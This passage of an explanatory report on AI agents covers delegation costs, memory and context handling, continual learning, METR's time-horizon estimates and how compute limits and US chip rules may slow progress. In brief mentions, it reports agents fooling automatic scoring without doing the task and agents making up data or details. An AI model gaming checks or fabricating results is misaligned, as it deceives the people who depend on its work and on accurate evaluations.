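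### When is an agent better than an assistant?

A scaffold also changes how much work is left for the user. Merali's participants got little help from text-only chatbots when a task required other software, because they still had to do most of the steps themselves. Yang and colleagues describe the choice between a conversational assistant and an agent with a simple model, in which the cost of a task with s steps is

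cost = f + m × s.

Here f is the fixed cost of giving instructions and checking the result, and m is the cost of each step. The agent has a higher f, since delegating a whole task takes more explanation and more checking. It has a lower m, since the user no longer carries out each step. The agent becomes cheaper when the number of steps exceeds

s* = (f of agent − f of assistant) ÷ (m of assistant − m of agent).

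As an invented example, suppose that instructing and checking take 10 minutes with an agent and 1 minute with an assistant, and that each step takes half a minute with the agent and 5 minutes with the assistant. The agent adds 9 minutes of instructing and checking but saves 4.5 minutes per step, so it takes less time on any task of more than 2 steps. If checking its work takes 30 minutes longer, the threshold rises to almost 9 steps.

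The model treats checking as a fixed cost, which may make agents look cheaper than they are. An accountant who has to check every entry in a month-end close spends more time on a longer close. That checking time belongs in m, and if checking a step takes as long as doing it with an assistant's help, the agent never becomes cheaper than the assistant.

Yang and colleagues used 10,000 matched pairs of sessions, each from one person using both Perplexity's search assistant and its agent. They estimate that the agent cut the average task from 269 minutes to 36. Nobody timed the tasks. The 36 minutes are 26 minutes of agent running time plus an assumed 10 minutes of human attention. The 269 minutes come mostly from assumptions about how long a person would take to do each thing the agent did, such as 15 minutes to write a new file and 5 to run a command. If the agent writes ten small files where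 a person would have written one, the method counts 150 minutes of human work.

A second estimate, from a language model that read only the requests, was 227 minutes. The researchers calculate that the time saving would disappear only if their list overstated human times by a factor of about seven. The agent therefore quite likely saved these users time, but how much is uncertain. The figure of 10 minutes for users' attention may be too low, because they sent the agent an average of 5.3 messages per session, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

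The evidence on quality is weaker. The researchers looked at whether a user's next message showed dissatisfaction, for example by correcting an error or repeating the request. Clear dissatisfaction followed 1.3% of the agent's responses and 2.9% of the assistant's. But a user who accepts a polished but flawed document counts as satisfied, as PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out. Three of the four researchers work for Perplexity. Yang and colleagues describe the users as early adopters and the savings as approximate.

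Independent research supports the claims about speed but not those about quality. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers on 16 long tasks in fields such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents were 88% to 97% faster and over 90% cheaper, but their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data or misused tools. Workers who used AI for help within their normal routine became 24.3% more efficient, while those who had it automate the work became 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. These agents are over a year old, and better ones should need less correction.

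Checking the work may also become harder as people delegate more. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), programmers preferred a coding agent to a chatbot and found it more helpful, but recognised that they understood the resulting code less well.

### Keeping everything in the context window

An agent that closes a company's books in April needs information from March. The simplest way to provide it is a context window long enough to hold everything. The model can then use the original invoices and emails, and nobody has to decide in advance what will matter.

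The cost rises quickly with the length of the task, because the scaffold sends the whole history again at every step. If each step adds k tokens, then n steps require

k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

input tokens in total. With 1,000 new tokens per step, 200 steps produce 200,000 tokens of material but require about 20 million tokens of input. Twice as many steps would need about four times as much.

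Providers reduce this cost by storing the processed history in a cache and charging less to reuse it. At a 90% discount, the 20 million tokens cost about as much as 2.2 million at full price. For example, Alier Forment and colleagues used Claude Code to build and run the seven-scaffold study over eight days. The sessions consumed 1.66 billion input tokens, 97% of which came from the cache, and the model read 437 tokens for every one it wrote.

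Long context windows also fill up. In Starace's experiment, some runs failed when their histories grew past 200,000 tokens, the limit for two of the models. Starace reran them with the scaffold set to delete the oldest tool results first. This keeps the agent running, but it may delete a fact the agent needs later.

A model may not use text well even when it fits in the context window. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents as the amount of text they must handle grows. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse with Anthropic's own agent framework than without it. The framework is designed to save space in the context window by summarising old material and letting the model start sub-agents. In some tasks about online courses, the model launched many sub-agents to collect quiz and assignment information but didn't give them the tools they needed. This used up much of the context, and the model had to start again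 and do the work itself. As the text kept growing, its work became careless, and it eventually invented some of the details.

### Notes and retrieval

Keeping notes in files, as Anthropic's memory tool does, is much cheaper. With retrieval, software searches a store of documents for passages that resemble the current text and adds them to the context window. The main running cost is the tokens the agent reads back.

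Notes help only if the agent writes down the right things, finds them when it needs them and acts on them. A search for a supplier's name will find a note that the supplier bills quarterly, but probably not a note that one office tends to underestimate its costs, because nothing on the invoice resembles that note. Notes can also become outdated, and a wrong note may cause the same mistake every month until someone deletes it.

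In the older estimates, the benefit of retrieval depends heavily on how well the stored text matches the task. The same method improved results as much as using about 43 times more training compute on Wikipedia text, but it helped very little on two other datasets. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* makes the more general point that an agent can have useful information and tools available without using them reliably.

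### Updating the weights

Developers can also train the model further on what happened at work, to build the knowledge into its weights. This comes closest to human learning. It doesn't take up space in the context window, and it could in principle capture skills that are hard to put into words.

In the cases that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, the extra training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, of which 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. A firm that wants its own model might pay $5,000, but most firms would not pay $500,000, especially every month. Developers can reduce the cost by training only a small set of additional weights for each customer.

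The harder problems concern what the model learns. Training on new material can damage older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training also needs many examples, whereas a new accountant can learn from a single correction. A manager can read and delete a note, but can't easily find or remove one lesson among billions of weights. A shared model trained on many customers' work might also reveal one firm's information to another. And each update changes the model slightly, so the firm would have to test it again before trusting it with the accounts.

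### Do AI workers need to learn on the job?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI has not had a larger economic effect mainly because models can't learn on the job as people do. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he described trying to use language models for jobs such as editing podcast transcripts. The results were passable, but he couldn't coach the models as he would an employee. He argued that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, notice their own failures and make many small improvements. He compared giving models written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong.

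Patel also rejects slow adoption as an excuse. If models were like human workers, he argues, companies should find them easier to take on than people. A model could read a firm's documents in minutes, and a firm that was happy with one copy could order more without the risk of a bad hire. Companies already spend enormous amounts on wages, so they would have a strong reason to buy. Aschenbrenner made nearly the same argument when he predicted that drop-in remote workers would spread quickly. Since this hasn't happened, Patel concludes that the models must still lack something important.

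Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, replied in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) that AI systems don't have to learn the way people do. He argued that if developers give a model enough context about the job, and enough reasoning to use it, the system will behave much as if it had learned. In his view, most of the problem is engineering, and better context management will largely solve it. Amodei and the researcher Sholto Douglas also expected the problem to be solved soon, although both work at Anthropic, which would benefit if customers believed this.

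Much of the disagreement is about whether the knowledge that makes an employee valuable can be written down. In bookkeeping, a lot of it can. If someone had pointed out the mistake, the agents in *MBABench-2.0* that used simple interest despite their instructions could have noted it for next time. A sense of which of a department's explanations need checking is harder to write down, and Patel's saxophone comparison is about this kind of skill.

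Lambert's position also requires models to make good use of the context they receive, and the *LOCA-bench* result shows a strong model failing to do so. Better training could fix this weakness, so it counts more against the systems of early 2026 than against his argument in general.

The evidence from adoption is ambiguous. OpenAI's finance department, for example, is still working towards a continuous close. Patel could point out that reluctant managers can't explain this, but the delay doesn't show that AI is held back by a lack of learning on the job. Rebuilding a finance department takes time even with very capable staff, and errors of judgement or a lack of access to old software would cause a similar delay.

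Developers have so far mostly followed the route Lambert described. Anthropic's memory tool stores files, its agent framework summarises old text, and Claude Code and Codex keep to-do lists for long tasks. None of these changes the model's weights. They make it easier for an agent to continue a job across sessions, which is less than Patel was asking for. Tests of memory are also limited. *YC-Bench* has models run a simulated startup, and *LOCA-bench* uses artificial tasks. A direct test would follow the same model through several months of a real job, with and without its memory, and compare how fast it improved.

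At present, people do some of the learning for the agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which uses OpenAI's data on Codex, found that the most intensive users were more likely to run several agents at once and to use "skills", which are saved instructions for a particular kind of work. A skill works as lasting memory that every agent in a company can use once someone has written it. But when a person has to notice what went wrong and update the instructions, the firm still pays for that person's time, and the agents can improve only as fast as that person works.

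## How fast are the tasks that AI agents can finish getting longer?

An agent that can work through a whole job is worth much more than one that needs help every ten minutes. METR measures this ability with the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months. By November 2026 the horizon had reached roughly a working week and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the evidence comes from software tasks that a program can score, and agents do worse on work that calls for judgment.

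### Timing people and agents on the same tasks

Aschenbrenner's comparison of models with schoolchildren lacked a unit, and test scores have a similar weakness. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that these scores can only rank models, because a small rise in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed measuring tasks by the time a person would take to complete them, which is a unit that is easier to grasp.

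METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions as the agents and work as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a re-analysis of METR's public data by Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

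Agents then try the same tasks, usually six times each, in a scaffold that METR chooses to suit the model. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Staff also look for attempts in which the agent fooled the program without doing the task, and correct those marks.

Next, METR fits a curve for each model that links human time to the chance of success. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives the formula in a compact form:

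p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve is easier to use when written as odds:

p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^b

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and b is 1 (both figures are invented). Its chances are then:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
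|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% horizon is where the curve passes 80%, which here is one hour. If b were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. Even with b at 1, the 99% horizon would be under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

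The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour task might take an agent less than an hour. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many agents could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

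An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. Of the sets of attempts by one model at one task, 83% ended all in success or all in failure, compared with about 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent. Running a failed agent again will therefore often produce another failure.

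### From a few minutes to a working week

The March 2025 paper covered models going back to GPT-2 in 2019. METR tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbolic curve to the models' time horizons, but steady doubling fit much better. METR didn't estimate where growth might level off, because the data showed no slowdown and any ceiling would have been a guess.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of test tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that this lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

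| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | about 3 times |
| January 2026 revision | since 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| January 2026 revision | since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |
| November 2026 update | recent models | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

Part of the speed-up in January came from the change of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to 214 minutes, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) also points out that the two sets aren't independent checks on each other, since they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs.

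The best models soon reached the limits of the new task set too. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Five weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. But Cotra warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model that succeeds at nearly every task could have a horizon just beyond the longest task or far beyond it. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

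METR addressed this with a new set of tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some would take people far longer than any task in the original set, and others are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

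A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between January's two estimates. The update suggests that the fast growth since 2023 has continued, but it isn't clear evidence of further acceleration. A rough check gives slower average growth, since going from GPT-4's three and a half minutes in March 2023 to 40 hours in November 2026 takes 9.4 doublings, or one every 4.7 months.

Small differences in the doubling time change forecasts a lot. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year, or about 50 working weeks, requires 5.6 more doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, agents would get there in about 20 months, in the middle of 2028, but if each takes seven months, they would need more than three years.

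The trend combines all the improvements developers made over the period, including those in training compute, post-training, reasoning at length and scaffolds. It therefore doesn't reveal how much of the growth would remain if one of these slowed down, which matters if compute becomes scarce. The software that runs the tests is probably a minor factor. When METR switched to different software in January, it repeated the old tasks with five models, and some estimates rose while others fell. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, for example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

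### Tasks that call for judgment

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer immediately. A model can attempt a coding problem thousands of times in training and learn from every failed test. Choosing a new research direction gives no such signal, because people may need years to find out whether the choice was good, and may disagree even then. The main uncertainty about the trend is therefore how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

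METR's November update included some tasks meant to test this. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

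Even so, the models have improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR rated the best designs "clearly below the bar", but it rates those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This rating seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful. METR's bar may be lower than the standard its staff would apply when adopting a design for their own research. Its researchers also design evaluations professionally, so a model that disappoints them might still satisfy a less demanding client.

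Two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. The update has few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

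The result fits the pattern of the leading agents' mistakes in *MBABench-2.0*, but it doesn't show that agents will always lack judgment. Agents improved at the evaluation task within a year, though there is too little evidence to say whether that progress is fast or slow.

### How reliable are the estimates?

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes for most task lengths but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so 5-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold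 increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Their estimates were better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting, on all twelve measures they used. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the correction mainly affects older models. For some of these, the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% confidence interval.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes, and the rescaled results almost matched METR's published line. The chart therefore seems to track real progress, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Their method also makes the future trend less certain, because the longest tasks in the data they used take about 30 hours and difficulty may not rise at the same rate beyond that. Going from week-long tasks to month-long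 ones might be much harder or much easier for an agent than going from day-long tasks to week-long ones.

Errors in the human times could also distort the results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested METR's practice of treating each human time as exactly known. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable:

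- Including the uncertainty in human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider.
- Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Averaging only the successes leaves out people who struggled, which makes tasks look shorter than they are.
- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

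An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. For a horizon of 40 hours, a factor of 2.3 in either direction gives a range from about 17 hours to 92. That range is wide, but with a doubling every 3.6 months, it is equivalent to reaching the 40-hour horizon about four months earlier or later.

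An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and has asked METR for the data to check this. The long tasks also have the least reliable times. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, and most of the human times in the November set are estimates. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors start with much less background knowledge than people who do similar work every day. This would partly offset the error from ignoring failures, but nobody has measured by how much.

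### Are the tasks too tidy?

METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks the result, whereas real work often involves vague instructions, missing information and colleagues who change their minds. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistically tidy, and that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of them. Models have improved since then, so the gap between tidy and messy tasks is more informative than the 30% figure.

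METR mostly agrees. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and its original paper found that agents did worse on the messier ones. In later research, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people over-interpret the graph in several ways, according to the writer Derek Thompson.

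METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, which supports the trend, although the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If an agent's horizon is a 40-hour week for software and a hundred times shorter for another kind of work, the shorter horizon is 24 minutes. If both double at the same rate, the shorter one would reach a week after 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the current pace. In that case, untidy tasks would delay the effects of AI but not prevent them.

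That argument depends on human time being a good guide to difficulty in other fields, and it often isn't. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply the method to video understanding, where task length poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed. They also cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A model can still improve on such tasks, but a horizon in minutes describes the improvement badly.

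AI companies now publish some internal data. In the week of METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do less well on tasks set by its employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the gap. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

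The comparison has weaknesses. METR had not measured these models, so Naam relied on estimates that convert scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities into METR horizons. Critics also suggested that some of the tasks set by employees may be impossible. If a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach the 80% success threshold. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is far larger than the errors that ErnestScribbler found in the human times, and OpenAI's own report provides evidence of a gap in the same direction.

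If horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap between the two would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that they grow much more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far less between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. That evidence covers only four months at one company, and staff may have set harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

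### What a horizon says about economic value

METR warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a full day of an employee's work. The people it timed were new to each task, like freelancers or new hires. An employee who knows the system might finish an eight-hour task in a few hours. In the month-end close, for example, the company's own accountant already knows which supplier bills quarterly and which department sends its invoices late. An outsider would need hours to find this out, and METR's method counts those hours as part of the task.

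METR also points out that its tasks come mainly from software, and that most jobs involve dealing with other people and goals that are hard to score, rather than well-specified problems with answers a program can check. An agent with a software horizon of a working week would therefore still fall well short of Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker.

A tenfold longer horizon does not make an agent ten times as valuable. Suppose tasks of one to eight hours take up 30% of an accountant's working time (an invented figure). When the horizon rises from one hour to eight, at most that 30% comes within the agent's range. Further growth adds nothing once the horizon covers the longest task in the job. The remaining work, such as judging whether a colleague's explanation is believable, is hard for reasons other than length. An agent also succeeds only half the time on tasks at its horizon, which makes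 its work on them worth much less to a buyer who can't easily spot the failures.

The horizon can also understate an agent's value. A firm can divide a month-long project into pieces short enough for the agent to finish, although someone has to divide it well and combine the results. An agent that works in minutes for a few dollars may also make some tasks worthwhile that no firm would have paid a person to do.

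The horizon is most informative about work that resembles METR's tasks, such as writing and debugging code with good automatic tests. For such work, the horizon's growth since 2023 is strong evidence that agents can take over longer tasks, despite the disputes over human times. Outside software, it is weak evidence of which jobs agents can do now. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

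## Would progress continue if compute became scarce?

Progress would probably slow rather than stop. AI companies need compute to train agents on long tasks, test new methods and run the finished agents, so a shortage would hold back longer tasks, tools and memory as well as models. Researchers disagree about how much progress would slow. If time horizons depended entirely on compute, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons, but horizon growth has sped up since 2024 without faster growth in training compute.

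### Where agents use compute

Agents learn long tasks mostly through reinforcement learning, which needs more compute as tasks get longer because the model has to finish each attempt before a program can mark the result. To use invented lengths, a single attempt of a million tokens would give one pass or fail result, while the same number of tokens used on maths problems of 1,000 tokens each would give a thousand results.

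The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, suggests that horizons grew faster after 2024 because companies scaled up reinforcement learning from a small base. At first, this took little extra compute. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%, but once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. The essay therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet.

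Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to train trial models to see which ideas work. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that training takes only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute and experiments take the rest.

Once built, agents use compute every time they run. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the number of tokens a model generates per task has grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. Tools and notes add to the compute used, since the model has to read the notes and whatever the tools return.

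### How fast compute is growing, and what could slow it

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November). That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, whereas Aschenbrenner assumed 0.5. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, these roughly account for the fivefold growth (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2), and most of it comes from higher spending. If spending stopped rising, better chips alone would multiply training compute by only about 1.5 a year.

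Compute spending is still growing fast, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' investment for the year at nearly $700 billion, still too little to meet demand.

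So far, the leading developers have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as total supply.

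Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling each year gives $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of current world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically by then. Very fast growth in compute may therefore depend on the economic boom that forecasters expect compute to cause.

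Construction takes time as well. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer must wait for more compute at different levels of investment:

| Investment | What the developer has to do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about 6 months |
| about $3 billion | build a data centre | 1–2 years |
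| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| about $300 billion | build a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

The largest sites already seem to be growing more slowly than the fivefold trend. The biggest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, a growth rate of about 2.2 times a year. Developers can partly get around this by training one model across several sites.

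Developers can also train for longer, but only up to a point. Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of around nine months in about 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

Epoch AI's trends page says that growth in training compute, costs and data centre power appears set to continue through 2030, while its May essay calls the growth in compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The essay doesn't predict a sudden halt, because even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips, the chips would improve, and researchers could still train new models.

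### Forecasting time horizons with less compute

Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, built a model of what a compute slowdown would do to time horizons. In the model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. Over time, this gives

growth of horizon = e × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute).

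Here e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%, and r is how much faster methods improve when experimental compute grows faster. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, the horizon grows at e × (1 + r) × g. Halving g then halves the horizon's growth rate.

They estimate e at about 0.45. With unchanged methods, ten times the training compute would therefore make the horizon 10^0.45 = 2.8 times longer.

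To test the model, the researchers looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were built with the same methods but very different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, horizon and compute formed a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, as predicted. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The researchers don't consider the result decisive.

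They then used OpenAI's forecast of its own spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028:

- An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.
- An agent with an 80% chance would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.
- If the flattening in the test is real, a one-week horizon at 50% would come seven years late instead of two.

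Longer tasks and higher success rates suffer longer delays because agents reach them later, when compute is already growing slowly.

Task horizons have grown faster than the old trend line projected. It put a one-month horizon in 2029, which at seven months per doubling implies a one-week horizon in late 2027 or 2028. METR's estimate had already reached roughly a working week by November 2026. Horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold on the old trend, while training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year. This doesn't fit a model in which horizons and compute always move in proportion.

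*METR Time Horizons* concludes that progress may depend less on compute than people thought, because companies can find new methods, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, that need only a fraction of their total compute. A less optimistic interpretation is that companies got a one-time gain by shifting compute to a neglected use, and that the old relationship between compute and progress will return. Growth so far fits both interpretations, but they imply different things for the next few years.

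The model also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software so fast that progress no longer needs more chips. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected compute limits to slow horizon growth somewhat, but also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. They have now reached that length. More research labour may not help much if experiments are what limits progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

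### What a slowdown would do to the current trend

Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months, or 3.33 times a year, and the growth of compute halves on a logarithmic scale. Compute would then grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year instead of 5.

- If compute drives the whole trend, the doublings fall to 1.67 a year, or one every 7.2 months.
- If compute drives half of it, 1.67 doublings a year continue as before and the other 1.67 fall to 0.83. The total is 2.5, or one every 4.8 months.

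The table adds a harsher case, in which spending stops growing and compute grows only through better chips. The figures in brackets show the time needed for horizons to grow from a working week to a working year.

| Growth of compute | Doubling time if compute drives half the trend | Doubling time if compute drives all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 3.6 months (20 months) | 3.6 months (20 months) |
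| 2.2 times a year | 4.8 months (27 months) | 7.2 months (41 months) |
| 1.5 times a year | 5.8 months (33 months) | 14.5 months (nearly 7 years) |

If compute growth merely halved, agents would become able to complete tasks that take a person a working year between seven and 21 months later, a delay that would make little difference to an economy over a decade. A freeze in spending would matter much more, but only if compute drives most of the trend.

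### A shortage in China

Chinese developers may soon face a shortage of compute. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies have rented them in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026, a new US rule restricted these rentals too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

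Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre they know will give Chinese companies "significant" computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each, which is a tiny fraction of Colossus 2. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

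Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another company, Z.AI, is behind schedule with a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and the rule could delay its release into 2027.

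This evidence supports the view that compute matters a lot, but it can't show how closely progress follows compute. Moonshot's figure is an expectation, and nobody has published how much of its compute is overseas. Z.AI's delay is also partly due to American companies getting better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

Z.AI has released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. Scarce compute gives developers a strong reason to look for such savings, but companies with plenty of chips can use the same design.

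### Do longer tasks make agents too expensive?

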